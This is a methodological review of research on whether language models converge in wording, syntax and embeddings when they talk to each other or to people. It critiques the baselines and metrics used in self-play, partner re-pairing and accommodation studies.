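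None of these results would show that the models share a representation of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. For example, two vision models might both place huskies near wolves because the animals look alike, or because both animals often appear in snow, and the models' neighbours would match in either case. The paper calls for tests based on what models do with their representations. Here, one could remove the snow from the photographs and see whether both models still treat the animals as similar.

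## Whether models move closer when they talk to each other

Conversation is a good place to test experimentally whether contact brings two models closer, because researchers can rerun a conversation with a different partner, whereas they can't rerun the history of a model family without its competitors. The models' parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any change appears only in the text they produce and ends when a new conversation starts with an empty context.

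### Swapping the partner

Suppose models A and B discuss zoos for ten turns each, and their answers become more alike. They may have influenced each other. But any two texts about zoos have a lot in common, A and B may have been similar before they met, and both may become more agreeable as any conversation goes on. To separate these explanations, researchers can:

1. Have each model answer the opening prompt alone, and measure the distance between the answers.
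2. Run many conversations between A and B on each topic.
3. Measure the distance between A's text and B's at every turn.
4. Re-pair the texts, by measuring the distance between A's text and what B wrote at the same turn of a different conversation on the same topic.
5. Check whether true partners move closer than re-paired ones do.

Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, write this comparison as a regression:

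similarity = β₀ + β₁ × partner + β₂ × turn + β₃ × partner × turn

"Partner" is 1 for true partners and 0 for re-paired ones. β₁ is how much more similar true partners are than re-paired ones at an average turn, β₂ is the change in similarity per turn among re-paired texts, and β₃ is the extra similarity that true partners gain with each turn. β₃ is therefore a difference-in-differences estimate, with the re-paired texts as controls.

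Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,319 conversations between people and GPT-4o. GPT-4o adapted strongly at its first turn and then levelled off, while the users' pronouns gradually became more like GPT-4o's. An analysis of β₃ alone would have missed most of the model's adaptation. Two versions of the analysis, with different random re-pairings, gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.003 for the users' gradual change, so one random re-pairing isn't enough.

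Comparing true partners with re-paired ones can change how a result is interpreted. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes so that the partner could identify them. On average, 97.9% of turns contained vocabulary that the two agents shared, compared with 98.2% for re-paired agents that had described the same shapes to other partners. Without that comparison, the first figure would look like extreme adaptation. Among people, the odds of shared vocabulary in a turn were nearly seven times as high for true partners as for re-paired ones.

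However, GPT-5's scores were already close to the maximum. Its turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared word. A finer measure might still find some adaptation.

Re-pairing can also miss convergence that happens the same way in every conversation. Suppose A starts at 0 on a line and B at 10, and in every conversation A moves to 4 and B to 6. True partners end 2 apart, but so do re-paired ones, so the comparison would show no effect even though the distance fell from 10 to 2. Re-pairing tests for adaptation to a particular conversation. Testing the influence of the partner model requires replacing that partner with another model or having A talk to a copy of itself (self-play).

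### Falling into the same loop

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, exchange text without any instructions. Each model received the other's text and continued it with at most 50 tokens. They ran 50 conversations, each starting from a different seed sentence, such as the first line of a novel or news article, and gave each model 25 turns.

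In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models ended up repeating the same or nearly the same text. One conversation began with train stations at night and ended in a list of sentences such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy." Maiti and colleagues measured the distance between consecutive outputs in four ways, including word overlap and cosine distance between embeddings. In the conversations that became repetitive, the cosine distance usually dropped sharply and stayed low.

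Consecutive outputs always come from different models, so a lasting fall in the distance between them means the outputs converged over turns. But it doesn't show that either model moved toward the other's way of writing, because a base model continues whatever text it receives, and the obvious continuation of a list of local shops is another local shop. Either model might have continued its own output in the same way.

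There is some evidence that models move closer when they talk to each other. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds. The conversations moved away from their starting point at first and then levelled off. A single model that read only its own output showed the same pattern, so the pattern may not depend on having a partner. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) reports that models discussing how to annotate texts became more alike in wording and meaning, but their range of concepts also shrank. A narrower range can raise similarity without any model moving toward another, as when two chatbots both become repetitive.

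Maiti and colleagues report no self-play, no re-paired texts and no measurement of the two models before contact, so their design can't show what the partner contributed. Re-pairing texts wouldn't be enough to show this on its own. Llama would probably be repeating a different phrase in another conversation, so true partners would look much closer than re-paired ones even if each model was only continuing the text in front of it. The most useful addition would be to run the same 50 seeds with two copies of Mistral and with two copies of Llama. If those pairs fell into loops about as often as the Mistral-Llama pairs, the loops would be weak evidence about the effect of contact between different models.

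Loops may also be less common among post-trained models. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, found repeating patterns at the end of 12 of 136 GPT-4o conversations and one of 136 Llama 3 conversations, and excluded them as faulty data.

### Seven models and twenty topics

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, included self-play. They had seven models debate 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, for 20 turns, with one side supporting and the other opposing. They embedded every response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

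In self-play, the models' texts started close together and then separated, with each model's texts moving toward their own region. Part of this initial closeness may be an artifact, because the spread across topics at the first turn is exactly the same for six of the eight models in the self-play analysis. This suggests that the first-turn data reflect the shared opening message rather than the models' own answers.

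To show that the regions are distinct, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the first model's responses. They count any score above 1 as separation, and every model scored above 1. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance already includes both models' spreads. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

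Other evidence for the regions is better. Repeated runs ended in similar places, and the models still separated when given neutral roles instead of opposing ones. Final responses also clustered by model more than chance would predict, though only weakly (0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1). The models seem to have characteristic endpoints, but the regions are broad and some overlap.

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and calculated how much closer they ended than in self-play:

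contraction = 1 − (distance after talking to each other) / (distance after self-play)

| Pair | Contraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | 63.5 to 72.2 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | 45.6 to 58.4 |
| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% | 26.4 to 37.9 |
| Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku | 2.3% | −5.9 to 10.9 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | −11.9 to 9.0 |

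Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs, and a second encoder gave a similar pattern. However, contraction is measured against the distance between the models at the end of self-play, rather than at the start of the conversation. For example, if two models start 0.20 apart and end 1.00 apart in self-play but 0.76 apart after talking to each other, contraction is 24% even though the distance between them grew. In that case, contact kept the models from separating as far as they would have in self-play, but they didn't converge over turns.

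Some of the contraction may also come from the models sharing a conversation. The two self-play endpoints come from separate conversations, which may have drifted to different aspects of zoos, while the two mixed endpoints come from the same one. Pairing one model's mixed endpoint with the other model's from a different run would show how much of the contraction this explains.

The mixed endpoints usually fell between the two self-play endpoints. Ko and Geiping measured this with a quantity they call partnerward pull:

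pull = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here m is A's endpoint after talking to B, and s_A and s_B are the self-play endpoints. A pull of 0 means A ended level with its own self-play endpoint, and 1 means it ended level with B's. The average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, and at least 98% of each model's values lay between 0 and 1.

The pull would be positive even if the models did not influence each other, so a positive value alone is not evidence of influence. If s_A, s_B and m were endpoints from three separate self-play conversations by one model, m would on average be no closer to s_A than to s_B, and the pull would average 0.5. For two different models the baseline is lower, but it is still above zero if self-play endpoints vary from run to run. Ko and Geiping checked for ordinary variation in sideways movement, away from the line between the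 self-play endpoints. This movement averaged 0.817 of the line's length, compared with 0.752 when they substituted self-play endpoints from other topics. The pull needs a similar check, using a second self-play run on the same topic.

The models' habits are separate evidence of influence. In self-play, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners made more of these comments when talking to Claude than when talking to copies of themselves. But similar text didn't always mean agreement. Grok's responses moved closer to its partners' in the embedding space while their stances remained apart, which can happen when an encoder responds to wording and style.

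### Reusing the previous turn

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) tested 16 Llama and Gemma models on written dialogues between people. Each model replaced one speaker's turns from the sixth turn on, while the other speaker's lines stayed the same, so only the model could adapt. The original replies provide a human baseline for the same turns.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) used these replies to study sentence structure. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun". Eberstadt then checked which of the previous turn's rules appeared in the reply, and repeated the check with an unrelated turn from another dialogue.

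All 16 models reused more rules from the actual previous turn than from the unrelated one. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of reuse were about 2.0 to 4.3 times as high. But the unrelated turn was usually on a different topic, so shared subject matter may explain part of the difference. This matters because Healey, Purver and Howes (2014), in *Divergence in Dialogue*, found that people repeat each other's sentence structures less than chance predicts after controlling for repeated words.

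All eight instruction-tuned models reused more of the previous turn's grammatical rules than people did. Four of the eight base models did too, and the other four did not differ detectably from people on this measure. However, the instruction-tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, which gives more chances for overlap. With the amount of structure held constant, every base model clearly exceeded the human level, while the instruction-tuned models either exceeded it by less or did not detectably exceed it.

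Eberstadt also measured shared words and the similarity of sentence embeddings. On both measures, all 16 models were closer to the previous turn than people were. Instruction tuning raised embedding similarity in all eight pairs of base and tuned models, but raised word similarity in only four. Neither measure was compared with a baseline of unrelated turns, so these results can't separate adaptation from staying on topic.

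Blevins and colleagues examined style, including reply length, function words and the share of new words. Models often matched the previous turn more closely than people did, and base models usually matched it more closely than instruction-tuned ones. Some of this matching isn't adaptation. The largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers, such as "some", than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Two turns without quantifiers count as a match, so using few quantifiers made the model seem to adapt.

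Neither study tests whether the distance falls as a conversation goes on. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) tracked real ChatGPT conversations turn by turn and measured how much more often a reply contains a type of word when the previous message does. ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as strongly as they matched ChatGPT's, with no consistent trend over turns in eight languages. This measure is closer to synchrony than to convergence, so the lack of a consistent trend doesn't rule out growing similarity.

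Kandra and colleagues came closer to testing for movement. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B 17 personas with different styles and had every persona talk to every other persona of the same model about what makes a good day. They then checked whether the grammatical rules a speaker used in the second half of a conversation were ones the partner had used in the first half. For GPT-4o, the odds of a match were about 22% higher with the true partner than with a random speaker from another conversation, compared with 26% in human telephone calls. The effect was larger for Llama. Differences in topic can't explain this, since all the models' conversations had the same topic.

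For one pair of personas, they also ran 520 conversations with each model and compared the speakers' use of grammatical rules in successive 200-word sections. The difference shrank throughout, most strongly at the start. This is convergence over turns, but it could also have a cause other than influence. Both speakers were the same model, so they would also become more alike if each gradually dropped its persona and returned to the model's usual style. Having each persona talk to a copy of itself and measuring the same sections would show how much the difference shrinks without the other persona.
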